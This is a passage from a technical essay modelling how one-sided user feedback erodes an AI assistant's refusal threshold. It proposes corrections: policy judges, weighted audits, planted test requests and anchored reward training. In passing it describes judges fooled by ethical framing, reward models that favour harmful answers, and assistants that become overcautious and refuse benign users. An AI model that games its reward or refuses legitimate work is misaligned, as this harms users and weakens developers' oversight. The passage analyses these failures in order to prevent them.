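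Even so, a deliberate decision can rest on one-sided evidence. Anthropic invites reports of wrongly blocked requests, and an engineer who reads hundreds of them could come to think the safeguards are too strict. The same reports would skew a reward model in a similar way, but the engineer can ask for tests on harmful requests before acting on that impression.

Other companies have moved toward stricter limits. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when their questions seemed harmless. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that the company also planned to give all users less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that it planned to end chats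 automatically when someone appeared to be fixating on violence. Few teenagers would have used thumbs-down ratings to request these restrictions. Anthropic's stricter cybersecurity classifier in June also followed outside researchers' findings and government action, not user ratings.

These decisions can outweigh drift, so a public assistant might become stricter even while feedback was pushing its threshold up. Their effects also depend on how well the company can identify the people they are meant for. OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals such as their behaviour, and an adult it mistakes for a teenager gets the stricter treatment until they verify their age.

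A new policy also changes which refusals are correct, so developers have to update the labels in their tests. If OpenAI kept its old labels, refusing to tell a 15-year-old how a particular lock works might still count as a false refusal. The model's refusal threshold would then appear to fall even if the model were just following the new policy.

Deliberate tightening can also hide drift from a developer who looks only at the total number of refusals. In the running example, if c rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the assistant would refuse about 510 fewer requests per 100,000 and miss 25 more harms. If a new rule then added 510 refusals about weapons, the total would return almost exactly to its original level, even though the assistant had become more lenient on every other topic.

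## Correcting the feedback

A developer has to change what the assistant learns from to stop the drift. Some designs remove misleading objections, some supply the missing feedback about harmful answers, and others limit how far users' reactions can move the refusal threshold. Companies already use versions of most of these designs, but the published tests cover only single steps, such as the accuracy of a judge, so the effects on the invented assistant's threshold are again derived rather than measured.

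### Checking each objection

In the running example, about 170 of the 620 objections come from people with harmful requests. A developer can have a language model check whether each disputed refusal was right under the written policy. This takes little compute because there are only about six objections per 1,000 requests.

The developer must then either discard unjustified objections or reverse them, so that they count in favour of the refusal. If the developer discards them, the 450 justified objections still push the threshold up, and it never settles. Reversed objections push it down. If every objection moves the threshold by the same amount, it settles at c = 0.95, where half of all refusals are correct, so the two groups of objections cancel out. The total loss is still 24% above the minimum, but the drift stops, even though the developer knows nothing about missed harms. Counting each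 reversed objection 2.7 times would hold the threshold at 0.5.

Reversal works only while correctly refused users keep complaining. With equal steps, the threshold would settle at 1.25 if they objected half as often as wrongly refused users.

Peng and colleagues greatly improved their reward model by having a large model check the negative feedback and correct the labels of valid refusals, which presumably gave those refusals better grades. Han and colleagues used a lightweight safety classifier to filter out examples and saw only marginal gains. This may be partly because they discarded examples instead of reversing their labels. Removing refusals that earned no heart doesn't add any marked as good, so a model trained to predict hearts will still have very few refusals among its positive examples. The lightweight classifier may also have made more mistakes. The two projects differ in too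 many ways to separate these explanations, but a developer can address both by using a strong judge and reversing incorrect labels.

Even a good judge becomes less useful as the threshold rises. Suppose it misjudges 10% of justified objections and 10% of unjustified ones. At c = 0.5, only 4% of the objections it accepts come from people with harmful requests. The share rises to 29% at c = 1.5 and 60% at c = 2.0, because almost no justified objections remain. A developer who adds a judge late should therefore lower the threshold first.

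A reply's presentation can also mislead a judge. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a 2026 test in which a model gave step-by-step help with a deepfake advertising campaign that used a brand's spokesperson without permission. The judging model rated the answer acceptable because it included a discussion of ethics. A judge needs only the request and the policy to decide whether a refusal was right, and if it sees nothing else, it can't make this mistake.

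### Leaving out unclear reactions

Many reactions don't show whether the user was satisfied. Peng and colleagues told their classifier to mark a reaction as neutral unless it had strong evidence otherwise, and then dropped most of the neutral ones, which keeps silence from counting as approval.

Kongsilp tested this kind of caution over weeks of training. A small separate model read the user's request and reaction, then either judged the reaction or abstained. The first version classified warm thanks for a failed attempt as full praise, with more than 90% confidence. The second was trained on a larger model's labels and judged only 30% of reactions. It classified about 3% of negative reactions as positive, but 8% for one type of task that Kongsilp had left out of its training.

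The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five shopping models that learned from its verdicts stayed close to those trained on true outcomes. By day 60, they had fallen to the level of models that judged their own work. Their lessons were still mostly correct, but there were too few of them.

Discarding unclear messages also changes which users the assistant learns from. An angry "this is useless" is clear, so it stays in the data. When a user rewords a refused request and adds an innocent reason, the message may look like a new request and be discarded, although it could be the best evidence that the refusal was wrong. A developer can recover some of this evidence by having a person read a sample of the discarded messages that followed refusals.

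Whatever the rule for unclear reactions, the missed harms among silent users stay hidden.

### Auditing decisions that nobody complained about

An audit fills this gap by having someone review requests whether or not the user reacted. Unlike the learner in apple tasting, the developer can do this without refusing anything.

Missed harms are hard to find because they are so rare. At c = 0.5, the invented assistant answers about 96,900 requests, of which 159 are harmful, so a random audit of 1,000 answers would find 1.6 missed harms on average. But most missed harms look suspicious, and 136 of the 159 (86%) lie within one standard deviation below the threshold. Auditing 1,000 of the roughly 13,600 answered requests in that band would find 10 on average.

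To audit the band, the developer needs a score for how harmful each request looks, which a safety classifier already produces. For a language model's refusals, the developer could send each request several times and look for those that the model sometimes refuses. Neither score will match the model's threshold exactly, so a real audit would find fewer missed harms.

Pinterest uses the same idea to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. The chance of selecting an item depends on how many people saw it and on a risk score. In three policy areas, adding the risk score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11. In the invented example, auditing the band raises the share about sixfold.

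A sample chosen this way contains a much larger share of harmful requests than the full set of answers does. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by giving each audited request a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. Suppose the developer splits 1,000 audits equally between the band and the remaining answers.

| Answered requests | Number | Missed harms among them | Audits | Requests each audit stands for | Missed harms found, on average |
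|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one standard deviation below the threshold | 13,591 | 136 | 500 | 27 | 5.0 |
| Further below the threshold | 83,316 | 23 | 500 | 167 | 0.14 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives 136 + 23 = 159, the true number. Without the weights, the developer would see about five missed harms in 1,000 audits and estimate almost 500 in all, about three times the true number.

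Auditing only the band finds the most missed harms, but it leaves out the other 23. Those are the best-disguised requests, and the audit would not detect an increase in them. An equal split is close to the best choice for estimating the total. Its standard error is about 87 missed harms, compared with 124 for a purely random audit, which would need roughly 2,000 reviews to do as well.

Dobi and colleagues avoid fixed bands by making the chance of selection rise smoothly with the risk score. For requests to an assistant, where each request counts once, their formula reduces to

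chance of selection ∝ s^γ + ε

Here s is the risk score, γ controls how strongly the audit favours risky requests, and ε is a small floor that gives every request some chance of being selected. In their simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the estimate's margin of error by 46%. Raising it to 4 made the margin nearly three times as wide as it was at 1, because a few unlikely selections had enormous weights. When the researchers made the risk score much less accurate, the margin widened by 63%, but the estimate remained almost unbiased.

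Reviewing thousands of conversations by hand is slow, so Pinterest uses language models for most of the labelling, at less than a tenth of the cost. The main danger is false positives. If a model wrongly labels 1% of benign requests as harmful, a random audit of 1,000 answers will flag about 10 benign requests and 1.6 harmful ones. An audit of 1,000 answers in the band will flag about 10 of each, and a person can review those 20 requests to tell which are harmful.

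Dobi and colleagues also give a correction for estimates made without this second review:

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

Here f is the share of acceptable items that the model wrongly labels as violations, and r is the share of violations it catches. Pinterest estimates both by having people review some of the sampled items. These items have to come from the same weighted sample, because a model may be much less accurate on risky items than on ordinary ones.

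Audits also reduce privacy, since someone may read the conversations of people who never complained. If a model does the first review, a person reads fewer of them. Reviewers still can't identify harm that the text conceals, as when a man describes his girlfriend's phone as his own.

The developer should also audit refusals, which takes far fewer reviews. About 73 of every 100 refusals in the running example are false, so the developer can learn a lot from a small sample about the benign users who gave up without objecting.

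### Planting requests with known answers

Test requests can give correct refusals the positive feedback that users almost never provide. The developer writes harmful requests, mixes them into the assistant's traffic or training prompts, and approves each refusal. Suppose the developer adds 200 test requests per 100,000 real requests, and they are as hard to recognize as real harmful ones. At a threshold of c = 0.5, the assistant refuses 168 of them and answers 32. The reward model gets 168 examples of good refusals, equal to the number of unjustified objections.

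The 32 mistakes provide as much evidence as users would if they reported a fifth of all missed harms, without anyone being harmed. If the developer has removed the unjustified objections, counting each mistake 14 times would balance the 450 remaining objections and hold the threshold at 0.5. If each approved refusal also moves the threshold down by one ordinary step, counting each mistake 9 times is enough.

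This balance holds only if the planted requests are realistic. If they look one standard deviation more harmful than real ones, the assistant misses about 5 of the 200 instead of 32. With a weight of 14 and no steps for approved refusals, the threshold would then settle at about 0.9. Public collections of harmful requests carry this risk because many of the requests are blatant. Better sources are harmful requests that the assistant missed and audits found, reworded so that it can't memorise them, and requests written by people trying to get past the safeguards.

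The developer also needs to plant benign requests that look dangerous, because an assistant trained only on planted harmful requests could learn to refuse anything that resembles a test. None of the planted requests should come from the test that measures H and FA.

Planted requests can check the auditors too. Pinterest uses a labelling model's estimates only after the model does well on items labelled by policy experts, and it repeats the check with fresh items. Human reviewers need similar checks, since their standards can shift when harmful requests are rare.

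### Weighting reports of missed harm

Reports of harmful answers lower the threshold, but they are so rare that each has to count for more than an objection. The right weight, w, follows from the drift equation. Suppose the developer has removed unjustified objections, a share q of falsely refused users object, and someone reports a share r of missed harms. The threshold stays still when

q × (1 − π) × FA(c) = w × r × π × [1 − H(c)]

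Solving for w gives

w = (q / r) × (1 − π) × FA(c) / (π × [1 − H(c)])

At c = 0.5 there are 2,252 false refusals and 159 missed harms, so w = 14.2 × q/r. If both kinds of error reach the developer at the same rate, each report should count about 14 times as much as an objection, rather than 22 times, which is the cost ratio.

Equal rates are unlikely, so q stays at 20% in the next table while r varies. The last column is based on an assumed threshold shift of 0.001 per objection.

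| Missed harms reported | Reports per 100,000 requests | Weight per report | Fall in c per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32 | 14 | 0.014 |
| 5% | 8 | 57 | 0.057 |
| 1% | 1.6 | 284 | 0.28 |

With a 1% reporting rate, a single report lowers the threshold c by more than a quarter of a standard deviation. Ten false reports from pranksters would lower it from 0.5 to about −2.3, and the assistant would refuse four in five benign users. A developer who gives reports this much weight has to verify each one before training on it.

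The weight also depends on a reporting rate that nobody knows. The threshold would settle at about 0.7 if the true rate were half what the developer assumed, and at about 1.1 if it were a tenth. The rate isn't constant either. Dobi and colleagues found that the share of views going to violating content was only weakly related to the number of confirmed user reports, and note that some users don't report content they were looking for.

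Missed harms found in audits are a better basis for the weight, because the developer knows how many requests the audits covered. If 1,000 audits near the threshold find 10 missed harms, each harm should count 45 times to balance the 450 justified objections. Reports are more useful as leads. For example, after a report about a hidden tracking app, the developer could search for similar requests to find out whether the assistant had made one mistake or hundreds.

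### Limiting what users' reactions can change

The developer can also accept one-sided feedback and limit its effect. Meta did this by adding a safety reward to the reward for hearts, but safety scores still fell. One reason may be that the safety reward applied only to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, while the heart reward applied to prompts from ordinary traffic. If that traffic included a harmful request, training could therefore reward the answer for its predicted hearts without scoring its safety.

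Scoring every reply for both safety and user approval would close this gap, but the result also depends on how the developer combines the scores. Suppose a polite refusal to explain how to hide a tracking app scores 1 for safety and 0.2 for approval, while an answer with full instructions scores 0 and 0.9. If the developer adds the scores with equal weights, the refusal scores higher, 1.2 to 0.9. If approval counts twice as much as safety, the harmful answer scores higher, 1.8 to 1.4.

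*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI multiplies an answer's helpfulness score by its safety score, so an answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. This works only if the safety model detects the harm, because a dangerous answer that the model wrongly scores as safe can still get the full reward.

#### Anchoring the threshold

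In the threshold model, a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the assistant acts as a leak towards a chosen threshold, c₀:

c(t + 1) = c₀ + γ × [c(t) − c₀] + δ × objection

The last term is δ when a request leads to an objection and 0 otherwise. The threshold settles where the pull back to c₀ equals the average push:

c − c₀ = δ / (1 − γ) × objections per request

With c₀ = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the threshold settles at about 0.6 if the leak closes 0.005% of the gap on each request, and at about 1.0 if the leak is a tenth as strong.

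The reference model that anchors each update has to stay fixed. If each update moves the threshold by 0.1 and the updated model becomes the next reference, ten updates can move it by 1.0 even though each one is small. Nie and colleagues used a reference that averaged the initial model with later versions from the same training, so their reference also moved. But they started each new version from the same Llama 3.1 model, which limited how much change could build up in the parameters.

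A general penalty may also do little to restrain refusals in particular. Refusals are about 3% of the invented assistant's replies, so training could change many of them while hardly changing its average reply. A stronger penalty for borderline requests would target the threshold more directly. But any anchor also preserves mistakes, so an assistant that starts out refusing too much will stay that way unless the developer moves c₀.

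#### Using reactions only to compare similar replies

Nie and colleagues eventually used predicted user reactions only to help choose training examples. That reduces the predictions' influence, but ranking the examples will still remove refusals if they score lower. A stricter rule would compare refusals only with other refusals and answers only with other answers. The assistant could then learn from users' reactions how to decline more politely or explain more clearly, but those reactions would not directly influence whether it declined.

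The drawback is that justified objections no longer correct anything automatically and have to go to the people who write the policy. Anthropic retuned its biology classifier this way, but the work took several weeks, so this route suits recurring problems better than individual mistakes.

Some objections show that the assistant needs to know more about the user. An assistant cannot verify a claim such as "I'm a nurse" in a chat, but Anthropic has a verification programme that gives life scientists access to some of its models with less restrictive biology safeguards. A developer that checks credentials once can act on such claims without loosening the safeguards for everyone who makes them.

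Nie and colleagues also added a check after their twelfth version disappointed users. The reward model trained on user traffic had rated that version highly, but a second one, trained on the company's internal traffic, had preferred its replies only 43.7% of the time. The team now treats a large gap between the two, or a preference above 65%, as a sign that training has gone too far. Comparing a reward model trained on user feedback with one trained on audited decisions could help detect drift in the same way.

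### Giving partial help instead of refusing

In all of these designs, the model still either refuses or answers. Yuan and colleagues instead trained OpenAI's models to give as much help as the policy allows, an approach they call safe-completion. They illustrate the problem with the either-or choice using a request for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The older model o3 gave full details when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when slightly different wording made the same request sound suspicious.

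The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, general guidance without operational details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses a reward that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score. A response with a minor violation loses only part of its safety score, and a refusal can earn some of the helpfulness score by giving its reasons and suggesting something safer. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity, and the test is now whether an answer would make the harmful act materially easier.

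To test the method, the researchers trained two models that differed only in the type of safety training and graded them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on clearly benign or malicious ones, though it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity. Its safe replies to malicious requests were more helpful by over one point on a four-point scale. In a separate comparison, human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy judged 90% of its replies safe, against 87% for the other model. They found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

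When the safe-completion model did give an unsafe reply, the harm was usually milder, so a missed harm does less damage. Withholding a full answer also does less damage when the user gets partial help. If the damage from each error were halved in the running example, the best threshold would stay at 0.5, because it depends only on the ratio of the two, but the total damage would be half as large.

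Users object less to partial help. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to imagine benign or malicious reasons for various requests and rate the replies. General information without actionable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. If the objection rate in the running example fell from 20% to 10%, users would make 310 objections instead of 620, and the threshold would drift half as fast.

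But the drift wouldn't change direction, because a user who gets general information about tracking apps can ask for the missing steps, and nobody asks for fewer. The drift would then affect how much detail the assistant gives as well as how often it refuses. It would also be harder to notice, because a request for more detail looks like an ordinary complaint about an incomplete answer. A judge that checks only objections to refusals would miss it, so the developer has to make the judge check complaints about partial answers too.

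The study also found that people imagining a malicious reason for their request reacted more negatively to refusals than those imagining a benign one, so refused users may not be equally likely to object regardless of their intent. If 30% of correctly refused users objected and the rate for wrongly refused users stayed at 20%, unjustified objections would rise from 27% to 36% of all objections. But the participants were role-playing, and real fraudsters may try again without complaining.

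Users may not notice what partial help leaves out, a risk that an open refusal doesn't have. Zheng and colleagues used replies that were deliberately vague and didn't admit to leaving anything out. A parent who asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler might mistake such a reply for a complete answer, and complaints would fall only because the parent hadn't noticed the problem. OpenAI's example of a safe-completion avoids this by stating which details it won't give.

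Standard training may also discourage partial help. Zheng and colleagues tested six reward models and found that they often scored partial help below every other way of declining, even though users liked it best. A developer who wants more partial help probably needs a reward designed to encourage it.

### Whether the corrections favour refusing

Critics could argue that these designs replace users' bias with the developer's. A company faces bad publicity when its assistant helps a stalker, but hardly any when a nurse gives up after the assistant refuses a legitimate question. If the company writes the policy, chooses the judge and labels the audits, it can dismiss justified complaints and label too many answers as harmful. The assistant could then become too strict while every internal measure showed improvement.

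*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* gives this argument some support. Pasch (2025) took about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' replies, and had two AI judges choose as well. Users preferred a refusal on ethical grounds 8% of the time, compared with 31% for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama 3 70B. The gap was much smaller for refusals that cited a technical limitation, so the judges weren't simply more tolerant of unhelpful replies.

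Even a small bias of this kind could have a large effect. Suppose the developer trains on the 450 justified objections and the 10 missed harms from audits near the threshold, counting each missed harm 45 times. If the judge also mislabels 1% of the benign requests in the audit as missed harms, and nobody checks its labels, the threshold settles at 0.3 instead of 0.5. The assistant then refuses about 3,560 benign requests instead of 2,250. The audits would have caused a drift in the opposite direction, while the developer believed they had prevented one.

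Pasch takes no position on whether the users or the judges were right. Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, and a user who wanted help with a fraud would prefer almost any other reply to a refusal. Agreement with users is therefore a poor goal for a judge. The judges in the study also compared finished replies, so mentioning safety could make a refusal more appealing to them. If a judge decides what the policy requires before seeing the reply, the wording of a refusal can't influence that decision.

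The developer can check for the remaining bias by auditing refusals as carefully as answers, planting both benign and harmful requests, and having outsiders label some of the same requests without knowing how the assistant responded. If the outsiders label far fewer requests harmful than the judge does, the judge is too strict. These checks allow the developer to measure the bias, including missed harms, which can't be measured from one-sided complaints.

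Audits can't show that the policy itself is reasonable. If it tells the assistant to refuse all questions about toxicology, every audit will count those refusals as correct. The developer should therefore keep the objections that the judge rejects, group them by topic and regularly show them to the people who write the policy. Many complaints from toxicologists would be good evidence that a rule needs review, even though they are poor evidence about where the threshold lies.

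### Where a small team should start

A team with 1,000 human reviews for every 100,000 requests can't build every protection at once. It should start with the ones that need the fewest resources, because the refusal threshold may already be drifting while the team builds the rest.

1. Measure the hit and false-alarm rates, choose a target threshold, and keep a fixed copy of the current model as a reference.
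2. Stop counting silence as approval. Use reactions only to compare refusals with refusals and answers with answers. This needs no reviews and removes most of the pressure on the threshold.
3. Have a strong model check each objection against the policy without seeing the assistant's reply. Spend 100 reviews checking its verdicts, including some of the objections it rejected.
4. Spend 800 reviews on answered requests, half of them near the threshold and half elsewhere, and the last 100 on refusals that drew no complaint. On average this finds about four missed harms and 73 false refusals. Use the weights when estimating totals.
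5. Turn the mistakes into new planted requests, both harmful and benign. With about 200 harmful ones per 100,000 real requests, the team no longer has to wait for audits to find enough missed harms to learn from.
6. Only then let checked objections move the threshold, balanced by the planted requests and anchored to the fixed reference. Repeat the original test after every update, and undo the update if c has moved by more than chance can explain.

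The team can open a channel for reporting harm at any point, since a single report may reveal something serious, but should investigate reports before training on them.

With only 100 reviews, a team would find about one missed harm, even if it reviewed only requests near the threshold. It would do better to use the reviews to check the judge and the planted requests, and to leave the threshold fixed until it can do more reviews.
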